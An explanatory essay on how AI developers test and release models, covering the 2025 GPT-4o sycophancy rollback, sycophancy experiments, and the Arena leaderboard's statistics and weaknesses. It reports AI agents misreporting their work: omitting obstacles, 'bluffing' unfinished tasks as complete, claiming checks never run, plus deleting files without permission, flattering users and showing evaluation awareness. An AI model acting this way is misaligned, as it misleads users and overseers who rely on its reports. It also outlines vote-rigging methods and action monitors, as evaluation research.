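Another objection is that a weak system can still have high stakes if enough people use it. According to an account quoted by Willison (2023), OpenAI employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It reached a million users in five days, and UBS analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. A fault that harms one user in 10,000 would harm 10 people among 100,000 users and 10,000 people among 100 million. Microsoft's waiting list at least let it control how many people were exposed, whereas anyone could sign up for ChatGPT. Many OpenAI employees, including some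 who worked on safety, did not realise that ChatGPT had launched.

Competition may also lead developers to release chatbots sooner than they would prefer. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, whom Mollman quotes, suggested that Microsoft had known about Sydney's behaviour, carried on anyway and forced Google to abandon its caution to keep up. Google and Microsoft announced their chatbots within days of each other, which fits this account but does not show what either company would have done alone. Matsakis cites the ethics consultant Reid Blackman, who argues more generally that it is hopeless to expect companies to make large financial sacrifices that the law does not require. On that view, a company may sincerely want to learn from each release and still make the next one before it has finished learning from the last.

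### A limited release in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described a much more cautious version of the policy, used for a model that works alone on difficult problems for long periods rather than for a chatbot. OpenAI reported that it first gave access to a limited group of its own staff and monitored what the model did. It saw unwanted behaviour that the existing tests had not caught, and paused access.

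OpenAI then turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to keep following instructions during long tasks, which its models had been worse at. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can stop the work, because steps that look harmless individually may be unacceptable together. It restored limited access only after making these changes. OpenAI now says that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so developers must combine testing with close monitoring and the ability to pause or reverse a release.

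This was closer to a traditional alpha test than to the launch of ChatGPT. Few people were exposed, they worked for the developer, and somebody was watching for trouble and could stop it. The drawback is that a company's engineers will not bring the same range of problems, moods and mischief as the general public. The tests had also failed in a similar way to Microsoft's in 2023. OpenAI notes that tests designed for models that work for shorter periods may miss what happens over longer ones.

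To check the new safeguards, OpenAI recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, then tested it in them again. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. But the recreations were imperfect and the model did not always repeat its earlier actions, so a run without misbehavior did not prove that the original fault was gone.

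## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: a failure that tests and trial users missed

People complained that Bing Chat was rude to them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that had almost the opposite fault, sycophancy. Users had liked the updated model in a trial before its release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

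OpenAI had published a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a few days earlier. Willison (2025), in a commentary that shares the longer account's title, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, found the shorter account thin but compared the longer one to a good engineering report on a service outage. Both OpenAI accounts are the company's own version of events, and neither gives the number of trial users.

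### Four checks and a weekend

OpenAI had already made several major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. For each update, it tests many small training changes separately, combines them into a single model and evaluates the result. The April update went through four kinds of checks.

| Check | What it covered | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Results generally looked good |
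| Expert spot checks | Long conversations between OpenAI's own specialists and the new model | Some testers thought the behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions on subjects such as suicide and health | Nothing that stopped the launch |
| Small A/B test | Thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the new model |

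None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The safety evaluations were also poorly suited to detecting sycophancy, because it can occur without a malicious user. The person it may harm is asking in good faith and is often pleased with the answer.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it saw that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation, which considerably reduced the problem. On Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults.

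### Why OpenAI overruled its testers

The spot checks came closest to finding the fault. OpenAI informally calls them "vibe checks" and uses them to catch what automated tests and A/B tests might miss. But the testers who felt uneasy did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but apparently nobody connected it with what the testers had noticed.

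OpenAI had good numbers for the update but also a vague unease about it. It launched the update because of the positive signals from trial users, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Willison considers that decision the company's biggest mistake in the episode.

The decision may have looked more reasonable at the time. Experienced testers probably have misgivings about many updates, and OpenAI does not say how often they had objected to one that turned out well. If they objected to most updates, their unease about this one was weak evidence of a problem. But the good test results were not evidence against their complaint, because the offline evaluations measured other things and the A/B test measured whether users were pleased, which a sycophantic model tends to achieve.

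### User approval in training and in the test

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score each reply, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals reflect, for example, whether a reply is accurate, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

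OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it alone. An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the approval signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has weight w and the main signal has the rest, the total scores are

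honest: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The flattering reply scores higher once w is greater than one third. Two changes that each gave approval a weight of 0.2 would do no harm separately, but together they would train the model to flatter.

The A/B test could not reveal this because it counted thumbs up, and training had already pushed the model towards replies that earn them. Such a test can confirm that the training worked, but it cannot show whether approval was the right goal. Meta had a milder version of the problem when it scored BlenderBot 3 with a classifier that had also helped to train the model. Public votes on chatbots can also favour agreeable replies.

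A larger trial would not have helped. Suppose that one rated reply in ten goes to someone with a plan they ought to reconsider. The old version objects to these plans and gets a thumbs up from 50 per cent of the people who rate the reply, while the new version praises the plans and gets 70 per cent. On all other replies both versions get 72 per cent. The overall approval rates are

old version: 0.9 × 72 + 0.1 × 50 = 69.8 per cent

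new version: 0.9 × 72 + 0.1 × 70 = 71.8 per cent

The new version has an advantage only because of the replies in which it gives bad advice. The next table shows how likely the new version is to win the A/B test, assuming the ratings are independent.

| Ratings per version | Standard error of the difference | Chance that the new version wins |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.4 points | 62% |
| 1,000 | 2.0 points | 84% |
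| 10,000 | 0.6 points | 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 0.2 points | Practically certain |

With 100 ratings, the developer has a fair chance of making the right choice by luck, but with 100,000 there is almost no chance of that. More ratings reduce random error, but they don't correct a test that measures the wrong thing.

Breaking the results down by type of conversation would not be enough, because approval rises most in the conversations about bad plans. Someone other than the user has to judge a sample of those replies, or the developer could ask users again after they have acted on the advice. OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

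### Experiments on sycophantic replies

The example assumes that people prefer replies that take their side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in two experiments with 1,604 people in the United States, reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. *Science* later published the work under the same title, with a third experiment (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026).

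One of the experiments closely resembled an A/B test. The researchers recruited 800 people who could remember a real conflict of a certain kind, such as having excluded somebody. Each person discussed it for eight rounds with one of two GPT-4o chatbots, assigned at random. The researchers had instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the reverse. They told participants only afterwards that the chatbot's opinion had been fixed in advance.

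The other two experiments used written descriptions of conflicts instead of real ones. Participants imagined being someone whom readers of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong, then read a single reply that either supported or criticised that person. In one experiment, with 804 people, the researchers also varied how warm and human the reply sounded. In the other, with 801, they told half the participants that a person had written the reply.

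The table gives the estimated effect of a sycophantic reply, compared with a critical one, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Described conflict, tone varied | Described conflict, stated author varied | Live chat about a real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
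| Willingness to use the source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In every experiment, people gave better ratings to the replies that made them less willing to apologise or make amends. A developer who had run the live experiment as an A/B test and looked only at the ratings would have released the sycophantic chatbot, and would have been confident in the choice because the difference in rated quality was between four and five times its standard error. Usage figures would have supported the same choice, because the sycophantic chatbot's users were more willing to come back. Measuring whether people return therefore probably would not fix the problem by itself.

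Participants could not easily tell when a chatbot was flattering them. They called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" or "fair" about as often as the critical one. Telling people that an AI had written the reply made them trust it less but did not reduce its effect on their judgement.

The experiments probably overstate the preference that OpenAI's test would have measured. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral chatbot, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some participants may therefore simply have disliked being condemned, whereas OpenAI compared two friendly versions. The participants also had only one conversation each, and their norms may not hold in other countries. Still, the direction of the effect matches OpenAI's observation that user feedback can favour more agreeable replies.

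The same researchers showed that a fixed test set can measure sycophancy quite easily once somebody has thought of doing so. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from the forum Reddit in which the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong. On average the models took the writer's side in 51 per cent of cases. They also gave the models thousands of statements that mentioned harmful or dishonest actions, and calculated

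endorsement rate = replies that endorse the action / (replies that endorse it + replies that reject it)

The average rate was 47 per cent. The exact value is debatable, because the rate excludes neutral replies and another model graded the replies.

### Whether the public release worked as a test

The episode can also be read more favourably, as a release that did what an open beta test should do. The public found within days what the offline evaluations and the A/B test had missed, and OpenAI reversed the update almost at once. OpenAI argues that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems such as changes in tone.

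A difference in numbers could explain why trial users liked the model but the public objected to it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. If only one in 10,000 was annoyed enough to complain in public, there would be 50,000 complaints, while a trial with 50,000 users would produce about five. Such a small minority would hardly affect the average ratings. After the release, the users who objected could also compare examples with one another.

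As with Bing Chat, though, a much smaller release could have provided similar evidence. If OpenAI had stopped at 1 per cent of users, the same rate of complaints would have produced about 500 from 5 million people, and 99 per cent of users would not have received the sycophantic advice. OpenAI does not say how many people acted on such advice over the weekend.

The public also noticed a sudden change rather than sycophancy itself. The 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested included a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, months before the outcry. If commercial chatbots were already siding about half the time with people who were in the wrong, users had been receiving a lot of flattery without much protest. A developer who waited for complaints would learn about an abrupt increase in flattery but could miss a high level that had built up slowly.

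### What became of the promised changes

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch, even on the basis of testers' impressions and even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, take spot checks more seriously and, in some cases, run an opt-in alpha phase for users who wanted to give feedback before a launch.

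The company has blocked at least one launch over behaviour. In September 2026 it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what it had been asked to do. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds that it did worse than its predecessor on evaluations of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and how it reported its actions. So the promise has had some effect, but OpenAI had test results to rely on here, and stopping a launch is harder when the only evidence is that testers feel uneasy.

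It is less clear what happened to the sycophancy tests. OpenAI published sycophancy scores for GPT-5 in August 2025. A year later, its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) had headings for hallucinations, deception and simulated conversations about mental health, but no safety or alignment heading for sycophancy. OpenAI may test for it under another heading, or it may test without publishing the results, in which case outsiders cannot compare one model with the next.

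The alpha phase now seems to differ from the original proposal. Fortune (2025) reported that "Alpha customers" had tried GPT-5.2 for several weeks before its release that December. These customers were companies, including the legal AI firm Harvey, the note-taking service Notion, Shopify and Zoom. OpenAI relayed their praise for the model's coding and use of software tools. GPT-6 Astra also went first to a limited set of organisations, but only days before paying ChatGPT users received it, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

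A trial with companies does little to test the use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI had named as one of the main lessons of the GPT-4o episode. A law firm's staff, for example, are unlikely to ask the model whether to leave a spouse or stop taking medication. Business customers are still useful testers of a model's work, and several weeks is long enough to find faults that a short trial would miss.

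### The early testers of GPT-6.2 Astra

In November 2026 outside testers with early access publicly criticised GPT-6.2 Astra, the model OpenAI recommends for the hardest projects, around the time of its launch. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) describes recurring complaints that the model got stuck in unproductive loops, abandoned tasks too early and wrote summaries that were needlessly hard to understand. One tester reported that a coding project performed worse after days of attempted improvements. Others praised the model for spotting problems that other models missed and for finding unconventional solutions.

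OpenAI's own tests partly supported the critics. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main findings of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra and its cheaper companion Sol did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but they were more likely to omit known obstacles from reports on their work, which can make an unfinished task look finished. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, so its good results on other tests of behaviour are somewhat less trustworthy.

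OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux replied that the company had made substantial changes in the last three or four days before the launch, and that some reviewers had missed them. If so, the trial was a limited test of the released model, because the testers' praise and complaints were both out of date and nobody outside the company had more than a few days to try the version that the public received.

Later reactions suggest that the changes did not remove the problems. About ten days after the launch, Mowshowitz (2026) found in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that feedback was mostly negative and that the model often had trouble working out what the user wanted. He gathers reactions informally, mostly from people who follow AI closely, so they may not represent ordinary users. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said at the launch that the company had more work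 to do on making the models "nice to work with".

As in 2025, OpenAI released a model that scored well but that some testers disliked. This time the testers could say what was wrong, and the company acknowledged part of it on the day of the launch. The fault was also easier for users to detect. A programmer whose project runs more slowly after several days' work has evidence that something went wrong, but someone whom a chatbot talked out of apologising may never learn that the advice was bad.

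## Arena: ranking models by public vote

OpenAI compared versions of its own model in its A/B test, and outsiders never saw the results. Arena, a public website, lets anyone compare models from rival companies and publishes a ranking based on users' votes. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, later changed its name to LMArena, and is now a company.

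*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how a vote works. A visitor types any prompt and gets replies from two models that the site has chosen and labeled Model A and Model B. The visitor can continue the conversation before choosing the better model, declaring a tie or rejecting both. The site hides the models' names until after the vote so their reputations can't influence it.

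Public voting avoids several problems of a fixed test set, because nobody has to write reference answers and visitors keep bringing new questions. Voting can also record small preferences that star ratings miss. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) analysed the site's roughly 240,000 early votes and found that they agreed well with the judgements of expert raters. By mid-2026, Arena reported 82 million votes and more than 10 million monthly users.

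### From votes to scores

The share of votes that a model wins is a poor measure of its quality, because a model that happened to meet weak opponents would look better than it is. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each competitor a strength π, and the probability that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

A model with a strength of 3 should win three votes in four against a model with a strength of 1. Arena's software finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Two models' scores can be compared even if the models were never paired in a vote, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them.

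Arena converts the strengths to a scale familiar from chess ratings, on which a tenfold difference in strength equals 400 points. If R is a model's score, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

| Difference in score | Share of votes the higher model should win |
|---|---|
| 18 points | 52.6% |
| 50 points | 57.1% |
| 100 points | 64.0% |
| 200 points | 76.0% |
| 400 points | 90.9% |

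The first row comes from a real ranking. For the week that ended on 6 September 2026, IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on a Chinese technology news site, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in first place with 1507 points and Moonshot's Kimi K3 Max in twelfth with 1489. Dividing the 18-point difference by 400 gives 0.045, and

1 / (1 + 10^(−0.045)) ≈ 1 / 1.902 ≈ 0.526

In 1,000 votes between the two models, the leader would win about 526, counting a tie as half a win for each. Many people could use both models for a week without noticing which was better.

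Each score also has a confidence interval, a range that allows for chance in the votes. The leader's score was 1507 ± 5, based on 27,189 votes. For a model facing opponents of about equal strength, the standard error of its score after n votes is roughly 347/√n points. For 27,189 votes this is 2.1 points, and a 95 per cent interval extends about twice that far on either side, or ± 4. Arena's interval is slightly wider, as expected given that the opponents' scores are also uncertain.

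Claude Opus 4.6 was second with 1505 ± 4, so the votes did not establish which of the top two was better. Arena now shows the range of ranks a model could have, given all the intervals, beside its exact rank. The leader's advantage over the twelfth model was probably real, but enough votes can establish a difference too small to matter to users.

The ranking also depends on how the scores are calculated. Researchers at the University of Michigan (2025) compared four ranking methods and found that they could give different results from the same votes. Arena has published its ranking code, so outsiders can at least check how it turns votes into scores.

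An Arena score measures a model only against its opponents. If every model began giving the same bad medical advice, the ranking would stay the same, even if visitors pressed "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* also reports that voters' standards have risen over time.

### Adjusting for length and formatting

Some models may win votes because their replies are long and neatly formatted. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, members of the Arena team, asked why GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high and Claude so low. They added measures of length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry calculation, which estimates how much each feature affects votes and removes that effect from the scores.

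A simplified version for length alone has the form

log-odds that A wins = a − b + c × (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

where a and b are the logarithms of the two models' strengths and c is the effect of length. Suppose that two models are equally good, that A writes 300 words and B writes 100, and that c is 0.5 (an invented value). The fraction is 200/400, or 0.5, so length adds 0.25 to the log-odds. A then wins 56 per cent of votes, which is worth about 43 points. That is more than twice the difference between the first and twelfth models in September 2026.

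When Li and colleagues adjusted for style, the ranking changed, and they concluded that style had a strong effect. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the method to emoji and emotional tone after noticing that newer models seemed more expressive than older ones.

The adjustment can be too strong, because a longer reply is sometimes better. Someone who asks for a medicine's side effects may be right to prefer a list of eight to a list of two. The adjustment can also be too weak, because it corrects only for features the researchers thought to count. It does not remove the advantage a model gets from sounding certain, or from sycophancy, which people tend to reward.

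### Unreleased models under code names

Companies also use Arena to test models before release. In spring 2024, a strong model called "gpt2-chatbot" appeared on the site, followed by two more with similar names. OpenAI later confirmed that one of them, "im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot", was a version of GPT-4o. After voting on an unreleased model, visitors see only its code name.

OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models, runs similar trials. In April 2025 it offered a free model called Quasar Alpha without naming the developer. It told users that OpenRouter and the developer would both keep their prompts. The model turned out to be an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which came out later that month.

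Testing an unreleased model on OpenRouter or Arena amounts to alpha testing by the public, because outside volunteers try a version that the developer can still change or abandon. On OpenRouter, a programmer can use the unnamed model in a real project for days and discover that it loses track of a long task. Arena visitors get an unreleased model by chance and may never get it again, so the developer learns mainly how often people preferred its replies. But Arena also shows how the model compares with its rivals, and nobody comes to rely on it before it is finished.

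Companies usually run alpha tests to find faults, but a trial on Arena also gives them a score to advertise. In April 2025 Meta announced that Llama 4 Maverick had scored 1417 points, which put it second. The votes were genuine, but they were for an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the version that the public could download. When Arena tested the downloadable version, it ranked 32nd.

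### Choosing the luckiest of many versions

Meta had tried many other versions. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied 2 million comparisons and 243 models, and collected further comparisons from the site between January and March 2025. They found 27 unreleased models from Meta on the main ranking in the weeks before Llama 4 was released, and ten from Google. Arena published scores only for models that it considered publicly available, so a company could try many versions, release the one with the best score and leave the other scores unpublished.

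This would raise scores even if all 27 versions were equally good. Each measured score is the true score plus a random error, and the company picks the version with the most favourable error. If Φ(z) is the probability that one version's error is below z standard errors, the probability that all 27 errors are below z is Φ(z)²⁷. It equals one half when

Φ(z) = 0.5^(1/27) ≈ 0.975, so z ≈ 1.95.

The average is slightly higher than this midpoint, so the top-ranked of 27 equally good versions should score about two standard errors too high. The next table gives this error in points, using the approximate standard error of 347/√n.

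| Votes for each version | Standard error | Expected excess for the best of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 points | 22 points |
| 3,000 | 6 points | 13 points |
| 10,000 | 3.5 points | 7 points |

With 1,000 votes each, luck alone would be worth more than the difference between first and twelfth place in September 2026.

Singh and colleagues tested this on Arena itself by submitting two identical copies of a model without telling its operators. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, and nine models ranked between them.

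Arena replied that the copies' confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary statistical noise. That is correct but does not answer the criticism, because a company that publishes only its best score takes advantage of that noise.

Arena had a better case on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues had simulated the gain by drawing versions from a distribution whose spread they chose. Their paper gives the gain as about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena calculated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The simple formula gives about 14 points for the same case, so Arena's figure is much closer to what luck alone would produce.

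Real versions also differ in quality, and Arena argues that helping companies find their best model is good. That is true if the version its voters prefer is also the best for the people who will use it. But a company can tune one version for the votes and release another, as happened with Llama 4.

### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena publish every score, including those of unreleased models, and limit each company to perhaps three versions at a time. Arena announced changes that included neither recommendation, but it promised to state that any company may test several versions and to mark which models it has retired. If a company tests more than ten versions at once, Arena will also call the released model's score "provisional" until it has 2,000 new votes.

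Votes cast after a model's release reduce the excess in its score because the company did not use them to choose the model. But if the earlier votes remain in the calculation, the excess shrinks gradually. A model with 3,000 votes from before its release and 2,000 from afterwards would still have three fifths of the original excess. Arena could remove the excess entirely by calculating the score from the later votes alone.

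The two sides also disagree about whether the practice was secret. Arena says it published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and has always treated companies equally. It also says it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, an AI company that competes in the ranking and employed several of the paper's authors. Singh and colleagues say that only some companies seemed to know they could test several versions at once, and that they found no academic laboratory doing so. Both accounts could be true if the policy was open to all but only a few companies understood what it permitted.

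### Who gets the data

A company with a model on Arena can collect the prompts that visitors send to that model. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of all the data and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received a combined 29.7 per cent. A single model from OpenAI or Google appeared in up to 34 per cent of a day's comparisons, while no model from the small company Reka appeared in more than 3.3 per cent.

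Arena objected that open models made up 40.9 per cent of the total, not 8.8 per cent. The figures differ mostly because they rest on different definitions of "open". The 8.8 per cent covers only models whose developers release the training code or data as well as the weights, and adding the paper's figure for open-weight models brings the total to 38.6 per cent. Arena also said that it shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience. This is reasonable for a website, but it gives the most data to the companies that are already ahead.

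Singh and colleagues then measured how much the data might help by training three copies of a small model on the same amount of material, varying the share that came from Arena. They had GPT-4o compare the copies' replies with those of Llama-3.1-8B on 500 challenging Arena prompts.

| Share of training data from Arena | Comparisons won on Arena prompts | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
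| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The copies trained on Arena data did much better on Arena prompts but no better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Arena pointed out that the experiment used no human votes, so it did not show that a model would gain as much on the real ranking.

Arena's own later work strengthens the worry. In October 2026 it reported training image generators using 5 million of its votes along with explicit scoring rules. One of them, FLUX.2-dev, rose to second place on Arena's live image ranking. Some of the improvement may be real, since people presumably prefer the new pictures, but the result shows how useful the votes are to a company that wants to climb the ranking.

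Visitors repeat some prompts, which makes training on old ones more useful. Singh and colleagues found that removing duplicates eliminated about 20 per cent of the prompts on average from November 2024 to April 2025. In January 2025, 7.3 per cent of the previous month's prompts were repeated word for word. Most of the test is still new at any time, which is an advantage over a published test set, but a company with one month's prompts already has a small part of the next month's test.

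The mix of prompts also changes more slowly, which affects the scores of retired models. Russian prompts rose from 1 per cent of the total in April 2023 to 15.7 per cent in December 2024. A model that was good at Russian but left the site in 2023 could not benefit from this increase. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, although Arena had listed only 47 as retired. In their simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the order of the others, because the calculation used the retired model's old results as evidence about the new mix of tasks.

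### Planted votes and rankings that flip

A voter who wants to rig the ranking must first work out which model wrote each reply. In January 2025 Yangsibo Huang, Milad Nasr and colleagues, some of them from the Arena team, showed that a program could identify the model behind a reply more than 95 per cent of the time. In a simulation, about a thousand votes were enough to change a model's rank. The researchers worked with Arena on defences, including measures to detect automated voting.

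The Bradley-Terry calculation shows why so few votes are enough. Against opponents of similar strength, each planted win raises a model's score by about 347/n points, where n is the number of votes the model already has. A model with 27,000 votes would need about 1,400 planted wins to gain 18 points and move from twelfth place to first, while a new model with 3,000 votes would need about 160 for the same gain.

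The attacker's main difficulty is that the site chooses which models appear. Rui Min, Tianyu Pang and colleagues estimated in the same month that any given model took part in only about 1 per cent of new comparisons. They got around this by also voting in comparisons that did not include the model they wanted to promote, since lowering a rival's score can move the promoted model up the ranking. In tests on about 1.7 million past votes, a few hundred planted votes were enough to improve a model's rank.

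Careless voters can also distort the rankings. Wenting Zhao, Alexander Rush and Tanya Goyal calculated in 2024 that if one vote in ten were of poor quality, whether from apathy or malice, a model's rank could change by up to five places.

Even when votes are honest, a few of them can decide which model ranks first. Jenny Huang, Yunyi Shen and colleagues looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader, and in one set of about 57,000 Arena votes, removing two was enough. They had searched for the two most influential votes, and removing two at random would almost never have the same effect. The leader also changed because the top two models were nearly level, which a confidence interval would show. Still, a model's current first place is a poor basis for choosing it or writing a headline about it.

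### When voters cannot check the answer

Even if Arena fixed all these problems, its votes would still measure only which reply people preferred. For a poem or a birthday message, that may be close to what a tester wants to know. But people who ask about a drug interaction or tax law usually don't know the answer, so they must judge the reply by how it reads.

*Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. It proposed scoring qualities such as accuracy separately. This made AI judges considerably better at assessing accuracy but did not significantly improve the judgements of crowd workers, who may not have known which facts were wrong.

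An example with invented numbers shows how this can reverse a ranking. Suppose that model A answers 95 per cent of questions correctly and model B 85 per cent, and that their errors are independent. People like B's style better, so they choose B 55 per cent of the time when they see no difference in accuracy. Voters who can check the facts always choose the correct reply if only one is correct. Only A is correct on 14.25 per cent of questions and only B on 4.25 per cent, which leaves 81.5 per cent on which accuracy doesn't separate them. The share of votes that A wins is

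voters who can check: 0.1425 + 0.815 × 0.45 ≈ 0.509

voters who cannot check: 0.45

Model A ranks above model B only if more than about 84 per cent of voters can check the answers. Otherwise B ranks higher, even though it is wrong three times as often.

Some visitors can check the models' answers because they ask questions they already know the answer to, such as how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". Singh and colleagues suspect that puzzles and mathematics problems are overrepresented because many visitors are software developers. They cite a sample of 33,000 prompts that included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer. The questions that voters can judge best may therefore differ from those for which people most need a correct answer.

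Arena has tried to narrow the gap. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a separate ranking for the 5.5 per cent of prompts that seem to come from experts, who are better placed to notice mistakes. In July 2026 Arena added a ranking that combines voters' preferences with the replies' factual accuracy. Arena therefore relies on whoever or whatever checks the facts, rather than on voters, to judge accuracy.

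### Testing agents without a vote

Voting works even less well for agents, because two agents may each work for 20 minutes on a task and produce dozens of files, which few visitors would compare carefully. In June 2026 Arena launched a ranking that uses no pairwise votes. Visitors give an agent their own work, and the site randomly chooses which model the agent uses, which is in effect an A/B test with dozens of versions. Arena then estimates each model's effect by comparing the average outcome of its sessions with a baseline across all the models.

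The method started with five measures of how a task went.

| Measure | What counts as success |
|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last press of an approve or disapprove button is an approval |
| Praise and complaints | The user's messages contain more praise than complaint |
| Response to correction | The user accepts the agent's attempt to fix a mistake |
| Recovery from errors | The agent needs few further commands after one fails |
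| Invented tools | The agent never tries to use a tool that doesn't exist |

The last two come from the computer's records, but the first three depend on the user's opinion, and some users leave without pressing a button or saying what they thought. Random assignment can't correct for a model that drives away dissatisfied users before they complain.

The tasks are at least real ones that people chose. In one week Arena recorded 160,480 tasks, of which 17.5 per cent involved writing code and 10.8 per cent involved research. By 22 November 2026, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) listed 1,064,228 sessions with 69 models.

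The agent ranking also offers some evidence on the dispute over GPT-6.2 Astra. In early December, Arena (2026) gave the model an overall score of 1,228, below the 1,277 of its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. This fits early testers' complaints that the new model was harder to work with. The new model also cost less, with a median of $4.25 per task compared with $6.95 for GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 1,432, at $11.57 per task.

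### The Alignment Index

Arena noticed that agents sometimes presented unfinished work as complete, which it calls "bluffing". A successful bluff would count in the agent's favour on the first two measures, because a user who believes the work is finished may approve it and thank the agent.

On 8 October 2026, Arena introduced the Alignment Index, which looks for such behaviour in 90,000 agent sessions with 27 models. According to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), it covers three kinds of failure: doing things the user did not ask for, attributing statements or facts to the wrong source, and falsely claiming to have completed a task. Arena reports that newer models do better, but that even the best still delete files without permission or claim to have run checks they never ran.

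Unlike Arena's other rankings, the index can count a failure against a model even if the user was happy. In the first results, OpenAI's models took several of the top places and a Claude Fable model came ninth, whereas a Claude Fable model had led the September ranking of text replies by popular vote. A high place in one ranking therefore does not guarantee a high place in the other, but the tasks also differed, so the results do not show that voters prefer less trustworthy models.

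A grader has to compare what the agent told the user with the record of what it did to detect a false claim. People could not read 90,000 long sessions closely, so a test of this size needs automatic graders. These have their own biases. Arena found in September 2026 that AI judges preferred their own replies 70 per cent more often than people did.

The sample is also small for detecting rare failures. If the sessions were evenly divided, each model would have about 3,300. By the rule of three, a model that never deleted a file without permission in that many sessions could still do so as often as about once in 1,100 sessions.

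### A business that ranks its customers

Arena's income comes partly from the companies it ranks. In September 2025 it began selling AI Evaluations, a service that gives AI developers and other businesses a detailed analysis of how models perform with its users. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that annualised revenue reached $100 million by June 2026. Customers pay by usage, so the income is not guaranteed to recur.

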